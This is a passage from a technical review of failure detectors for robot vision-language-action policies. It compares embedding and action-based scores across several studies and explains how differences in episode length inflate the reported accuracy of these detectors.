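The figures also suggest that the embedding score flagged most successes. OR flagged 95% of successes and AND flagged 35%, so the two scores' individual rates must add up to at least 95 + 35 = 130%. Action-chunk entropy alone flagged 44% with nearly the same settings. If OR used the same windows as AND, the embedding score alone must have flagged about 86%. Requiring both scores to raise an alarm would then have removed few of the entropy score's false alarms, which fits the small gains in simulation.

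*VLA-FAIL* instead raises an alarm when either of its two scores crosses a constant threshold, because the scores detect different failures. Its check on successive action chunks works well when the robot makes fast, jerky movements. Its last-layer distance tends to do better when the robot repeats the same action in a loop or falls back on a default movement that doesn't suit the scene. Requiring both scores to cross their thresholds would miss failures that trigger only one.

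The better choice also depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. Römer and colleagues give surgical assistance and warehouse work as examples. In surgical assistance, an early warning may justify more false alarms. In a warehouse, a misplaced object is often harmless, but a person has to check every alarm.

### What the false-alarm limit covers

FIPER raises an alarm only when both of its scores exceed their thresholds, so the conformal limit on each score's false alarms also applies to the joint alarm.

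A conformal threshold's guarantee covers only successful rollouts from the same conditions as the calibration data. In the example of 100 episodes, a 5% limit allows about three false alarms among the 63 familiar successes. All 20 unfamiliar successes could also raise alarms without violating the guarantee, bringing the total to about 23 false alarms in 83 successes, or 28%.

The guarantee also doesn't apply to the rule that sets a separate quantile at each step, which gave FIPER its best results. Under the two rules it does cover, FIPER flagged 13% and 16% of successes, while the targets averaged 5.5%. This excess doesn't contradict the guarantee, because most of the successes in four of the five tasks came from changed conditions. But it does show that the guarantee offers little assurance when a robot meets new conditions.

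### Old thresholds and new towels

The hardware tests by Xu and colleagues show the same problem with two-armed robots. In one task, the robot folds a red towel twice and pushes it to the corner of a table. The changed version starts with a crumpled towel, which was rare in the training data, and adds a blue spatula that the policy had never seen. The robot still folded the towel in 29 of 50 attempts. The changed version of the spill-wiping task uses a green towel, and the robot still wiped up the spill in 26 of 50 attempts with one policy and 38 of 50 with another.

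When thresholds were calibrated only in ordinary conditions, most scores became less accurate, and some raised false alarms on almost all of these successes. In the folding task, an alarm that always sounds is wrong 58% of the time. Thresholds from ordinary conditions had worked well in simulation, where the change was a 10-centimetre upward camera movement during the attempt. So a threshold that works under one kind of change may fail under another.

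Xu and colleagues reply that such successes, often slow or jerky, should perhaps count as failures. This is a fair point, since a robot that barely manages to fold a towel may well need help. But they report no separate rating of quality, so they are using the false alarms themselves as evidence that the labels were wrong. A better test would have people rate the videos without knowing the detector's scores. *EqC* (2026), which studies robots that keep learning after deployment, instead labels every completed task as a success, so needless takeovers in unfamiliar scenes count against a detector.

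The practical remedy is to recalibrate in the new conditions. For the folding task, recalibration used 17 of the 29 successes, leaving 12 successes and 8 failures for testing. At a success rate of 58%, collecting 17 successes takes about 29 attempts, during which the robot has no properly calibrated alarm. Recalibration also raises the threshold, so the alarm can miss failures that the old threshold would have caught.

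A probe trained on labelled failures can still mistake an unfamiliar input for a failing robot. If most failures in the training data come from darkened images, the probe can learn to recognise darkness instead of failure. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) therefore argues for testing a probe on kinds of visual change that were absent from its training data.

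### Failures that look familiar

In the opposite case, the robot fails although nothing looks unusual. *EqC* lists slipping contacts, hidden objects and accumulating control errors among the common causes in ordinary set-ups. Some of these causes soon become visible. In FIPER's rope task, twisting the rope around its own axis changed how it bent. This change wasn't visible in the first image, but the rope sprang back once the robot had laid one end on the table.

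Other failures look normal to the end. A robot may smoothly stop halfway through a task, or confidently place an object in the wrong location. Agia puts these in a separate category, failures of progress, which a monitor can detect only over a longer period. Erratic motion, by contrast, should trigger an alarm as soon as possible, because the robot may knock something over.

A policy that ignores its instruction can look just as normal. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a VLA trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of attempts on 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for one trained with them. When the scene usually shows which task to do, training does little to make the policy use the instruction. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that π₀.₅ completed a task in 29 of 30 attempts when told not to do it.

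A robot may also keep moving skilfully when its input is unfamiliar. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) found that altered instructions made VLAs carry out other behaviours from the demonstrations. In one test, the policy chose the wrong object but still followed it correctly after it had moved.

The policy's embeddings may still contain the information needed to detect such mistakes. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, a linear probe on late layers identified the type of instruction with over 99% accuracy, even where the behaviour hardly changed. A novelty score could therefore rise for an odd instruction, but it might rise in the same way for a harmless rewording.

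Some failures are partly due to chance. *Online Evolution Strategy for Flow-Matching VLA Policies via Self-Supervised Trajectory Distribution Optimization* (2026) ran one policy repeatedly in the same scene with different starting noise, and some attempts succeeded while others failed. Small differences in the first action chunks changed the later observations, which then changed the later chunks. *You've Got a Golden Ticket* (2026) points out that when the sampling procedure is deterministic, the starting noise is the policy's only source of randomness. In that paper, 300 fixed noise vectors produced a wide range of routes around a set of obstacles.

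Suppose a policy fails in three of ten attempts from exactly the same starting scene. A score computed only from the observation has the same value at the first step of all ten, so at best it can indicate a 30% risk. Action-chunk entropy has the same limitation, apart from sampling error, because it describes the whole range of actions the policy might take. Only a score that evaluates the chosen chunk, such as ReAP's forecast, could distinguish a chunk likely to fail from one likely to succeed before the robot moves.

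### Reacting only to changes that lower performance

Another approach is to measure whether the robot has become worse at its task, regardless of how unfamiliar the inputs look. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) counts a change of environment as a shift only if it raises the policy's expected cost. The cost of an attempt lies between 0 and 1, and for grasping it is 0 for a success and 1 for a failure.

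Their method first trains the policy in a way that yields an upper bound C̄ on its expected cost in the training environments, valid with high probability. The robot then makes n attempts in the new environment, with an average cost of C_new. If the new environment were no harder than the old one, the chance of an average at least this high would be at most

exp(−2nτ²), where τ = max(C_new − C̄, 0)

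When this number falls below a chosen level, such as 0.05, the detector reports a shift. A second version of the test can also report that the environment is no harder than before, and it limits both kinds of error. If the evidence supports neither conclusion, it returns "unknown".

Farid and colleagues trained a simulated arm to grasp 500 mugs, with a bound of 0.1 on its failure rate. When they replaced the mugs with bowls, the detector flagged a shift after four attempts in simulation and three on a real arm. For example, three failures in four attempts are enough, because the failure rate then exceeds the bound by τ = 0.65 and the formula gives 0.034.

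In a second experiment, a simulated drone had to avoid obstacles. One new arrangement of the obstacles looked different but left the expected cost almost unchanged. Two standard novelty scores, both computed from the policy's output, flagged 100% and 98.6% of the test sets from this arrangement, while the task-driven detector flagged 0.1%. On a real drone, the task-driven detector also detected a strong wind from a fan, which no embedding of the policy's depth image could have revealed because the image contains no information about wind.

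The detector needs many more attempts to detect a small loss of performance than a large one. At a significance level of 0.05, it needs about 1.5/τ² attempts, where τ is the amount by which the failure rate exceeds the bound. If the bound is 10% and the failure rate rises to 20%, the detector needs about 150 attempts, about 30 of which fail. Ten flights of the real drone through narrower gaps were not enough to declare a shift.

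The robot also has to fail before the detector can react, and the detector's result describes the environment, not the current attempt. An operator can learn from it that bowls are giving the robot trouble, but not that the robot is about to drop this one. Farid and colleagues suggest avoiding these failures by using predicted costs instead of incurred ones. That would require a reliable failure predictor, which is the original problem.

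## Embedding scores compared with scores computed from actions

An unusual embedding doesn't always mean the robot is failing, so an engineer may prefer to monitor the policy's actions. In FIPER's tests, action-chunk entropy alone had a higher balanced accuracy than any single embedding-based score. Other studies that computed both kinds of score on the same rollouts reached different conclusions about which works better, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in test setup.

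### Comparing batches of chunks or single chunks

Three of the four studies below include STAC, which samples a batch of action chunks at every policy call and compares it with the previous batch over the moments that both cover. One common measure of the difference is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It uses a kernel k, which is 1 for two identical plans and falls towards 0 as they differ:

MMD² = average k within the old batch + average k within the new batch − 2 · average k between the batches

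Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and k is 1 for two plans on the same side and 0 otherwise. If both batches of plans are split evenly between the two sides, MMD² is 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 · 0.5 = 0. If the robot then starts to go left and every plan in the new batch goes left, MMD² is 0.5 + 1 − 2 · 0.5 = 0.5. The score rises even though the robot has only settled on a good route.

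A check that takes less compute compares the action chunk the robot is executing with the next one. Once the robot has settled on the left route, both chunks follow it. But while the policy still samples both routes equally often, two successive chunks will follow different routes half the time, even though the distribution of plans hasn't changed.

Embedding scores take less computation because they need no extra action samples. Xu and colleagues sampled 256 action chunks per step for STAC, which took 1.45 seconds on a workstation graphics card, compared with 0.04 seconds for logpZO. *SAFE* reports that drawing even ten samples instead of one makes the VLAs π₀ and π₀-FAST 1.52 and 2.21 times slower, respectively.

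### Nine scores on single-task policies

Xu and colleagues compared nine scores, none of which used failed rollouts. Five use only the observation embedding: logpZO, lopO, CFM, PCA with k-means, and NatPN, which estimates how much training data supports a prediction. Two use both embeddings and actions: random network distillation and DER, a network that estimates its own uncertainty about the action. STAC and SPARC use only actions. SPARC measures how smooth a motion is from its frequency spectrum.

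In the four simulated tasks, robots put a nut on a peg, move a can, pass a hammer between two arms and assemble a tool frame. Xu and colleagues ran each task in ordinary conditions and with a bumped camera, and used two accuracy measures, which gave 16 comparisons. Each setting had 1,000 or 2,000 test rollouts.

| Score | Input | Among the top three | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| logpZO | embedding | 11 of 16 | 9 or 10 |
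| Random network distillation | embedding and actions | 10 of 16 | 2 |
| STAC | actions | 9 of 16 | 4 |
| PCA with k-means | embedding | 3 of 16 | 0 |

The paper gives logpZO nine first places in a figure caption and ten in the text. Either way it has the most, but STAC is closer than this suggests, because one of the accuracy measures favours sensitive detectors. Xu and colleagues define weighted accuracy as

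β · TPR + (1 − β) · TNR

where β is the share of rollouts that succeed. On the can task in ordinary conditions, 98% of attempts succeed, so an alarm that always sounds would score 0.98. They report that logpZO did best on this measure, while random network distillation was better at balancing the detection rate against false alarms.

The threshold also put STAC at a disadvantage. The other scores used a time-varying band, while STAC used a constant threshold on a running total, as in its original version. In all eight settings, STAC's average detection time was later than the average end of a successful attempt, which would make it nearly useless in practice.

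Xu and colleagues also gave STAC the time-varying band. On the nut task in ordinary conditions, its average detection time fell from step 352 to step 119, while successful attempts took 151 steps on average. STAC now detected failures before the average success time in six of the eight settings. Its weighted accuracy rose in five settings and fell in three. The original threshold therefore caused most of STAC's delay.

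On the two hardware tasks, logpZO was among the top three in nine of 12 comparisons and random network distillation in eight. Xu and colleagues left out STAC because it was too slow to run on the robot. SPARC was the only remaining score that used actions alone, so the hardware experiments didn't compare embedding scores with agreement between action chunks.

### New tasks with vision-language-action models

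*SAFE* tested embedding-based and output-based scores on three VLAs. The table shows AUROC on unseen tasks. For SimplerEnv, a set of simulated copies of real robot scenes, *SAFE* used a public reimplementation of π₀. The last column is calculated from the published figures and leaves out OpenVLA.

| Score | OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | π₀-FAST, LIBERO-10 | π₀, LIBERO-10 | π₀, SimplerEnv | Published average | Average without OpenVLA |
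|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP probe | 0.735 | 0.804 | 0.733 | 0.848 | 0.780 | 0.795 |
| Nearest neighbours (cosine) | 0.695 | 0.846 | 0.703 | 0.713 | 0.739 | 0.754 |
| logpZO | 0.529 | 0.831 | 0.732 | 0.747 | 0.710 | 0.770 |
| Single-chunk agreement | – | 0.812 | 0.694 | 0.704 | 0.737 | 0.737 |
| STAC, ten samples | – | 0.853 | 0.479 | 0.622 | 0.651 | 0.651 |
| Variance of ten sampled actions | 0.654 | 0.745 | 0.752 | 0.679 | 0.708 | 0.725 |
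| Least likely token | 0.538 | 0.694 | – | – | 0.616 | – |

The published averages cover different benchmarks, because chunk agreement doesn't apply to OpenVLA and token scores don't apply to π₀. On the three benchmarks where both logpZO and single-chunk agreement apply, logpZO averages 0.770 and single-chunk agreement averages 0.737. The published average for logpZO is lower, at 0.710, because it also includes OpenVLA.

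The distance and density scores also used failed rollouts, while the action and token scores used labelled rollouts only to choose settings. A difference in performance between the two groups could therefore come from the failure labels instead of the embeddings.

Action scores still performed best on two of the four benchmarks. STAC was best for π₀-FAST, which often fails on LIBERO because its actions become unstable. However, STAC's lead over nearest neighbours was far smaller than the variation between task splits. For π₀ on LIBERO-10, the best score was the variance of the gripper command alone, at 0.752, compared with 0.547 for the variance of the hand's translation. The useful signal was therefore mostly whether the sampled chunks agreed on opening or closing the gripper.

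On the real Franka arm running π₀-FAST, single-chunk agreement had an AUROC of 0.38 on unseen tasks, compared with 0.60 for Euclidean nearest neighbours and 0.64 for the MLP. A value below 0.5 means successful rollouts usually had the higher failure score. One possible reason is that some policies fail by freezing. While the robot is frozen, the policy may keep predicting nearly the same chunk, which looks like perfect agreement.

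### Measuring accuracy and warning time together

*VLA-FAIL* compares its last-layer Mahalanobis distance with four scores computed from actions, using no failures to fit any of them. One is its own version of single-chunk agreement, which uses the three coordinates of the predicted hand position. For each coordinate d, it takes the average difference between the two predictions for the same moments and divides it by the range of motion in the new chunk:

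mismatch = (1/3) · Σ_d (average |old − new|) / range

A difference of 1 cm in one coordinate contributes 0.1 to the sum if the hand is about to move 10 cm along that coordinate, but 0.5 if the hand is about to move 2 cm. A minimum range stops sensor noise from producing large scores when the robot is almost still. The detector then smooths the mismatch with a running average that gives the previous value a weight of 0.9, because a policy can change its plan once without failing.

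The other action scores are STAC, action-chunk entropy and the policy's diffusion loss on its own chunks. Each uses 32 samples, which is too slow for live use, so the researchers computed them afterwards from recordings. They tested two VLAs, X-VLA and π₀.₅, on six real tasks, with about 80 rollouts per policy per task, and in simulation on LIBERO-Plus.

To judge accuracy and speed together without choosing a threshold, *VLA-FAIL* introduces the area under the penalized detection time curve. At each threshold, it computes the share of alarms that are correct (the precision P) and the average normalized detection time T over all failures, counting a missed failure as 1. It discards any threshold for which another is at least as good on both measures and better on one. With the remaining thresholds in order of increasing precision, the area is

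Σ (Pₖ − Pₖ₋₁) · Tₖ

and covers precision from the failure rate up to 1. Lower is better.

Suppose half of all attempts fail. An alarm that always sounds immediately has a precision of 0.5 and a detection time of 0. A stricter threshold gives a precision of 0.8 and a detection time of 0.4, and the strictest useful threshold gives a precision of 1.0 and a detection time of 0.7. The area is 0.3 · 0.4 + 0.2 · 0.7 = 0.26. A detector whose precision never exceeds 0.5 at any threshold has an area of 0.5, the worst possible value here.

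The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, where higher is better, followed by the detection-time area. The real-task columns show the published figures averaged over the six tasks.

| Score | X-VLA, real | π₀.₅, real | X-VLA, simulated | π₀.₅, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer distance | 0.91 / 0.20 | 0.72 / 0.33 | 0.87 / 0.20 | 0.64 / 0.52 |
| Single-chunk agreement | 0.95 / 0.22 | 0.83 / 0.31 | 0.96 / 0.27 | 0.75 / 0.46 |
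| Alarm from either of these | 0.94 / 0.19 | 0.77 / 0.31 | 0.94 / 0.18 | 0.72 / 0.47 |
| STAC | 0.48 / 0.45 | 0.78 / 0.37 | 1.00 / 0.31 | 0.45 / 0.67 |
| Action-chunk entropy | 0.91 / 0.22 | 0.67 / 0.40 | 0.82 / 0.20 | 0.73 / 0.43 |
| Diffusion loss | 0.93 / 0.21 | 0.71 / 0.38 | 0.79 / 0.25 | 0.63 / 0.55 |

Single-chunk agreement is more accurate than the last-layer distance in every column. For X-VLA, the distance still has the better detection-time area, so it must usually warn earlier. For π₀.₅, the distance's lower accuracy cancels out this advantage on average. When π₀.₅ stacks T-shaped blocks, both scores have a precision-recall area of 0.95, and the distance has the better detection-time area, 0.10 against 0.12.

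The embedding distance can warn earlier than single-chunk agreement because it doesn't need smoothing and can react to an unusual state before the motion becomes erratic. Single-chunk agreement has to wait for erratic motion, and smoothing then delays the warning further. If the mismatch jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, its running average is only 0.10 after the first policy call and passes 0.5 at the seventh.

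Chunk agreement outperforms embedding distance most on tasks with jerky failures. For π₀.₅, its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.95 on the blocks task and 0.99 in the kitchen, compared with 0.73 and 0.62 for embedding distance. On the drawer task, embedding distance scored higher with both π₀.₅ (0.69 versus 0.62) and X-VLA (0.90 versus 0.83).

Combining the two scores makes the result less dependent on the task, but it doesn't always improve the alarm. On the real tasks with π₀.₅, the combination had an accuracy of 0.77, compared with 0.83 for chunk agreement alone, and about the same detection-time area.

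STAC's results vary the most. In simulation, its average precision-recall area was 1.00 for X-VLA and 0.45 for π₀.₅. On the real tasks the order reversed: X-VLA scored 0.48 and π₀.₅ scored 0.78. The number of samples was the same throughout, and *VLA-FAIL* doesn't explain the reversal. STAC's result on one policy in one simulator therefore doesn't reliably predict how it will do elsewhere.

### When the scores need a threshold

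Some rankings change once each score has a fixed threshold. For the real tasks, *VLA-FAIL* calibrated the thresholds on 20 successful rollouts with a false-alarm target of 5%. Each threshold is then the highest of the 20 rollouts' peak scores, so a single unusual successful rollout can set it.

On the blocks task with π₀.₅, the embedding distance detected only 3% of failures, although its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.73. Chunk agreement detected 82%. On the mixer task, chunk agreement detected only 17% of π₀.₅'s failures, while action-chunk entropy detected 77%.

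The fixed-threshold results for LIBERO-Plus are probably mislabelled. For X-VLA on one group of tasks, the reported detection rate is 1.00 for the distance alone and 0.89 for the combined alarm. But the combined alarm sounds whenever the distance crosses its threshold, so it must catch at least as many failures as the distance alone.

### Three embedding scores on the same features

Embedding-based scores can differ because of their features as well as their formulas. *VLA-FAIL* isolates the effect of the formula by giving Mahalanobis distance, random network distillation and logpZO the same last-layer features with the same fixed noise. The table again shows the precision-recall area followed by the detection-time area, averaged over the six real tasks.

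| Score | X-VLA | π₀.₅ |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.91 / 0.20 | 0.72 / 0.33 |
| Random network distillation | 0.92 / 0.20 | 0.73 / 0.35 |
| logpZO | 0.90 / 0.21 | 0.76 / 0.33 |

On average, the three scores perform almost equally well. All of them do much worse on π₀.₅ than on X-VLA, so the policy and its failures matter more here than the choice of score. The scores differ more on individual tasks. With π₀.₅, logpZO did better than the Mahalanobis distance on the blocks task (0.88 against 0.73) but worse on the mixer task (0.61 against 0.77). The two learned scores were trained only once on every task except the kitchen, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

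The test doesn't completely isolate the effect of the formula, because the scores also handle the positions in a chunk differently. The Mahalanobis score takes the largest distance over the positions, random network distillation averages its error over them, and logpZO models the whole chunk at once. Still, the result gives little reason to expect that replacing a Mahalanobis distance with a learned density will by itself improve an alarm.

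### A probe that reads only actions

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, ask whether a detector needs embeddings at all. (They are a different group from the one behind the surgical detector FoMo-FD.) Their probe computes two numbers from the chunks the policy produces anyway. The first is the average squared difference between successive chunks over the moments they share. The second is the length of the current chunk when all its actions form one long vector:

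magnitude = √(‖a₁‖² + … + ‖a_H‖²)

Large commands often precede a failure, for example when the robot makes an oversized correction. If the policy represents actions as changes in position, the size of a command measures how far the robot is about to move. If it represents them as absolute positions, the size also depends on where the hand is. OpenVLA has no overlapping chunks, so the first number becomes the squared difference between one action and the next, which measures how abruptly the command changes.

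A small recurrent network with about 24,000 weights turns the two numbers into a probability of failure. It also receives the elapsed time and an embedding of the written instruction from a separate language model. ActProbe is still a supervised probe, trained on successes and failures with the outcome as the label at every step. It doesn't use the policy's internal activations, so it suits a policy that an engineer can run but not inspect.

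The table gives AUROC on unseen tasks, computed from the highest score in the first quarter of each rollout. RoboCasa is a set of simulated household tasks.

| Detector | π₀, LIBERO-10 | OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | GR00T, RoboCasa | π₀.₅, RoboCasa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActProbe | 0.714 | 0.738 | 0.763 | 0.738 |
| MLP probe from *SAFE* | 0.589 | 0.679 | 0.615 | 0.710 |
| LSTM probe from *SAFE* | 0.592 | 0.559 | 0.613 | 0.731 |
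| Single-chunk agreement | 0.652 | – | 0.738 | 0.660 |
| Nearest neighbours (cosine) | 0.572 | 0.420 | 0.703 | 0.444 |

On average, ActProbe beats the MLP by 0.09 on unseen tasks but by only about 0.01 on seen ones. Single-chunk agreement, which involves no training, also beats both embedding probes for π₀ and GR00T. These results are good evidence that action signals carry over to new tasks better than embedding probes do, at least with 50 rollouts per training task.

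Two details weaken the comparison. A quarter of a failed rollout can be longer than a quarter of a successful one, so access to the elapsed time may help ActProbe. Huang and colleagues also fitted their logpZO baseline to action sequences, so its results are not evidence about embedding densities.

Much of ActProbe's performance also depends on the instruction. On RoboCasa's coffee-making tasks, its AUROC was 0.823 with the correct instruction, 0.628 with none and 0.400 with one from an unrelated type of task. The MLP scored 0.774. If tasks differ in difficulty, an instruction that identifies the task can raise AUROC without providing any information about the current attempt. The study doesn't separate this effect from better use of the action signals.

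Action signals have the advantage of meaning roughly the same thing for different policies. A version of ActProbe trained on GR00T, when applied to π₀.₅ without retraining, had AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.70 on six types of task. An embedding probe generally can't be moved between policies in this way.

On a real humanoid robot, the version trained in simulation classified 11 of 24 attempts correctly, compared with five for the MLP and one for single-chunk agreement. It clearly did best, but the result is still poor, since always predicting the more common outcome would get at least 12 right. All three detectors used thresholds from simulation, which may account for many of the errors.

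### Why the rankings disagree

The next table lists the main differences between the studies.

| Study | Data given to the scores | Metric | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, simulated | successes only; 256 samples for STAC | balanced and weighted accuracy | logpZO |
| Xu and colleagues, hardware | successes only; no STAC | balanced and weighted accuracy | logpZO |
| *SAFE*, unseen tasks | successes and failures for embedding scores; one or ten samples for action scores | AUROC | MLP probe on embeddings |
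| *VLA-FAIL* | no failures; 32 samples for three of the action scores | precision-recall area and detection-time area | single-chunk agreement on accuracy in three of four settings; mixed on time |
| Huang and colleagues, unseen tasks | successes and failures for trained probes; also time and instruction for ActProbe | AUROC in the first quarter | ActProbe |

Failure data helps embedding scores most on familiar tasks. On the three *SAFE* benchmarks where both scores apply, cosine nearest neighbours had an average AUROC of 0.860 on seen tasks and 0.754 on unseen ones, while single-chunk agreement fell only from 0.742 to 0.737. The gap between the two scores was much smaller on unseen tasks, so a study of familiar tasks will tend to favour embeddings. In Podolinsky and colleagues' tests, too, a distance score with access to failures did best on several sets of seen tasks.

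The policy determines which action scores can be computed and what its failures look like. STAC and single-chunk agreement suit a policy whose motion becomes unstable when it fails, but not one that usually fails by freezing or by smoothly doing the wrong thing.

The number of samples affects STAC in particular. The random error of an average shrinks with the square root of that number, so it is about five times larger with ten samples than with 256. *SAFE*'s weak results for STAC therefore don't contradict the stronger ones of Xu and colleagues. But more samples don't guarantee a better alarm. In *SAFE*, a single chunk did better on average than ten, and *VLA-FAIL*'s single-chunk check beat STAC with 32 samples on nearly every real task.

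The detectors also differ in their threshold rules. ActProbe reports a 12.7% gain in a combined measure of F1 and detection time, but it uses a constant threshold while the earlier detectors use time-varying bands, so the gain can't be attributed to the score alone. AUROC avoids this problem, but if only 20 successful rollouts are available for calibration, the score with the highest AUROC may still miss most failures.

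## How episode length inflates detection results

ActProbe receives the elapsed time as an input, but other detectors can benefit from it too. Successful rollouts usually stop when the robot completes the task, while failed ones often run to a time limit. If an alarm at any step marks the rollout as a predicted failure, a detector that only counts steps can wait until most successful rollouts have ended and then flag the rest. Elapsed time is legitimate evidence because the robot has it at run time. But a timer can provide it, so embeddings are useful only if they add information beyond elapsed time.

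Differences in episode length can raise AUROC even when a score carries no information. Suppose the score is random noise, independent from step to step, and every failed rollout lasts twice as long as every successful one. When one failure is paired with one success, the highest score is equally likely to fall on any step, and two thirds of the steps belong to the failure, so an AUROC computed from peak scores is 0.67. Length raises the AUROC even more when the score is a running total, such as the MLP score in *SAFE*.

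### The best a step counter can do

*EgoOddball* gives an upper limit for any detector whose alarm depends only on the step number. Let F_S(τ) be the share of successful rollouts that have ended by step τ, and F_F(τ) the same share for failed ones. An alarm right after step τ flags exactly the rollouts still running, so its detection rate is 1 − F_F(τ) and its true negative rate is F_S(τ). Its balanced accuracy can therefore be at most

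½ · (1 + D), where D = max over τ of [F_S(τ) − F_F(τ)]

D is the largest gap between the two length distributions. Suppose nine of ten successes end by step 30, the tenth takes 38 steps, and every failure runs to step 38. Then D is 0.9 − 0 = 0.9, and the ceiling is 0.95. The counter reaches this ceiling by raising an alarm at step 31, which catches every failure and flags one success in ten. Because the alarm comes so late, each caught failure counts for only 1 − 30/37 = 0.19 in time-weighted accuracy, and the total is (0.19 + 0.9)/2 = 0.54.

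Computing the ceiling requires only the lengths and outcomes of the rollouts. Li and colleagues computed it for 25 released sets, and it was at least 0.76 in 21 of them.

| Released rollouts | Number of sets | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| FIPER, five tasks | 5 | 0.76–1.00 |
| Sentinel, PushT | 13 | 0.97–1.00 |
| Sentinel, real chair-pushing | 1 | 1.00 |
| Sentinel, covering an object | 3 | 0.52, 0.53, 1.00 |
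| *SAFE*, π₀-FAST on LIBERO-10 | 1 | 1.00 |
| *SAFE*, π₀-FAST on a real Franka arm | 1 | 0.62 |
| *SAFE*, OpenVLA on a real WidowX arm | 1 | 0.50 |

In the four sets with low ceilings, most successful rollouts also run to the limit. Every WidowX rollout, for instance, lasts exactly 50 steps. FIPER and Sentinel may share their chair-pushing rollouts, so the sets may not all be independent. A high ceiling shows only how much of a detector's accuracy could be due to time, not whether the detector relies on it.

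### A step counter in FIPER's pipeline

The ceiling somewhat overstates the counter's performance, because the best step is chosen using the test rollouts. For a fairer comparison, Li and colleagues ran FIPER's official code on its released rollouts and added the number of steps so far as another score. The counter used the same windows, calibration rollouts, threshold rules and method of selecting settings as the real detectors.

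| Task | Balanced accuracy, counter | Balanced accuracy, FIPER | Time-weighted accuracy, counter | Time-weighted accuracy, FIPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 0.726 | 0.661 | 0.511 | 0.542 |
| Stacking | 0.500 | 0.732 | 0.500 | 0.617 |
| PushT | 0.971 | 0.712 | 0.525 | 0.554 |
| Pretzel | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.498 | 0.676 |
| Chair | 1.000 | 0.969 | 0.833 | 0.836 |

On four of the five tasks, the counter matches or beats FIPER's balanced accuracy. Stacking is the exception only because the counter's selected settings never produced an alarm there. An alarm after 91 steps, the 95% quantile of episode length among the calibration successes, would have caught 99% of the stacking failures and flagged 3.5% of the successes.

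On PushT, FIPER often raises an alarm before the counter does, but many of its alarms are false. At a calibration quantile of 95%, about four fifths of the failures that FIPER caught had an alarm before step 29, when the counter would have sounded. Both methods catch nearly all failures, and the counter does better overall because it raises no alarm in 94% of successful episodes, compared with 44% for FIPER.

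Time-weighted accuracy gives the counter no such advantage: it was never significantly better than FIPER, and it was clearly worse on stacking and the pretzel. But a counter with its step chosen on the test rollouts could still reach 0.646 on stacking and 0.570 on PushT, slightly above FIPER on both.

Sentinel's released scores lead to a similar result. Its main setting compares a running sum with the final sums of successful calibration rollouts. Under that rule, the counter had a balanced accuracy of 0.89 to 1.00, and no version of STAC was reliably better on any set.

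### Changing only the stopping rule

To test the cause, Li and colleagues ran a frozen GR00T N1.7 policy for 816 new rollouts on four SimplerEnv tasks. They let every rollout continue to the time limit and scored it, then scored the same rollouts again as if each had stopped at its first success. The counter's balanced accuracy rose from 0.500 to 0.965. Only the stopping rule changed, since the policy, scenes and outcomes were identical, so it accounts for the whole difference. This result is nearly guaranteed when successes end well before the limit, as they do in many robot benchmarks.

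Two other groups found the same effect on LIBERO tasks. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) collected 262 failures from π₀.₅ and OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that predicts action chunks. Every failure ran to the limit of 220 steps, and the number of action chunks alone predicted failure with an AUROC of 1.000 on every data split. A monitor that counts how long the robot's hand has barely moved had an AUROC of 0.979 over whole rollouts but 0.637 when limited to an early window of each task.

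*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026), which comes from a different group than *EgoOddball*, compared four scores on 500 rollouts of OpenVLA-OFT. Three of the scores measure how much the predicted actions differ when the instruction, the image or the hidden activations change slightly. Successful rollouts took a median of 13 policy calls, and failed ones took 28.

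| Score | AUROC, whole rollout | AUROC, first five policy calls |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between successive chunks | 1.000 | 0.629 |
| Disagreement, noisy activations | 1.000 | 0.539 |
| Disagreement, altered images | 0.959 | 0.444 |
| Disagreement, reworded instructions | 0.836 | 0.480 |

With only 14 failures, none of the figures in the last column is distinguishable from 0.5, so the test can't rule out a real early signal. In a harder version with 51 failures, disagreement between reworded instructions reached 0.600 over the first five calls, while the other scores stayed near 0.5.

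### Giving every rollout the same window

The simplest remedy is to cut all rollouts to the same length. According to Li and colleagues, the main AUROC in *SAFE* uses each rollout's peak score up to the length of the shortest rollout for that task. On LIBERO-10, truncation lowers the AUROC for the score of the least likely token from 0.88 to 0.63.

Truncation equalises rollout lengths within a task but not between tasks. Suppose task A has a shortest rollout of 20 steps and fails in 5 of 50 attempts, while task B has a shortest rollout of 60 steps and fails in 30 of 50. After truncation, a step counter peaks at 20 in every rollout of A and at 60 in every rollout of B. Its AUROC over both tasks pooled is 0.77, although it doesn't separate failures from successes within either task. On real LIBERO-10 rollouts, the truncated counter had a pooled AUROC of 0.59, and a baseline that used only each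 task's failure rate in other rollouts reached 0.843. Computing AUROC separately for each task avoids this problem, as does using a test set with equal numbers of successes and failures in each task.

Scoring only a short opening window also misses late failures. On four of FIPER's tasks, the shortest rollout is only 16 to 24% of the maximum length. Ahmed and colleagues had the same problem with LingBot-VLA, whose failed rollouts run to the limit. They scored only the opening frames, where length alone has an AUROC of 0.50, and MIND reached just 0.58 on a pot-lifting task. In 58 of the 91 failures on that task, the robot had already grasped the pot with both arms, so most of the mistakes came after the scored frames.

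Alternatively, an engineer can let every rollout continue for a fixed time after success. This removes the counter's advantage but takes more robot time, and the robot may disturb a finished task.

### Comparing only rollouts still running

Landmark evaluation, which comes from medical statistics, can test a detector at later steps. One keeps only the rollouts that last longer than a chosen step L and checks whether the detector has raised an alarm by step L. At that point every remaining rollout has run for the same number of steps, so a step counter treats them all alike and has a balanced accuracy of exactly 0.5.

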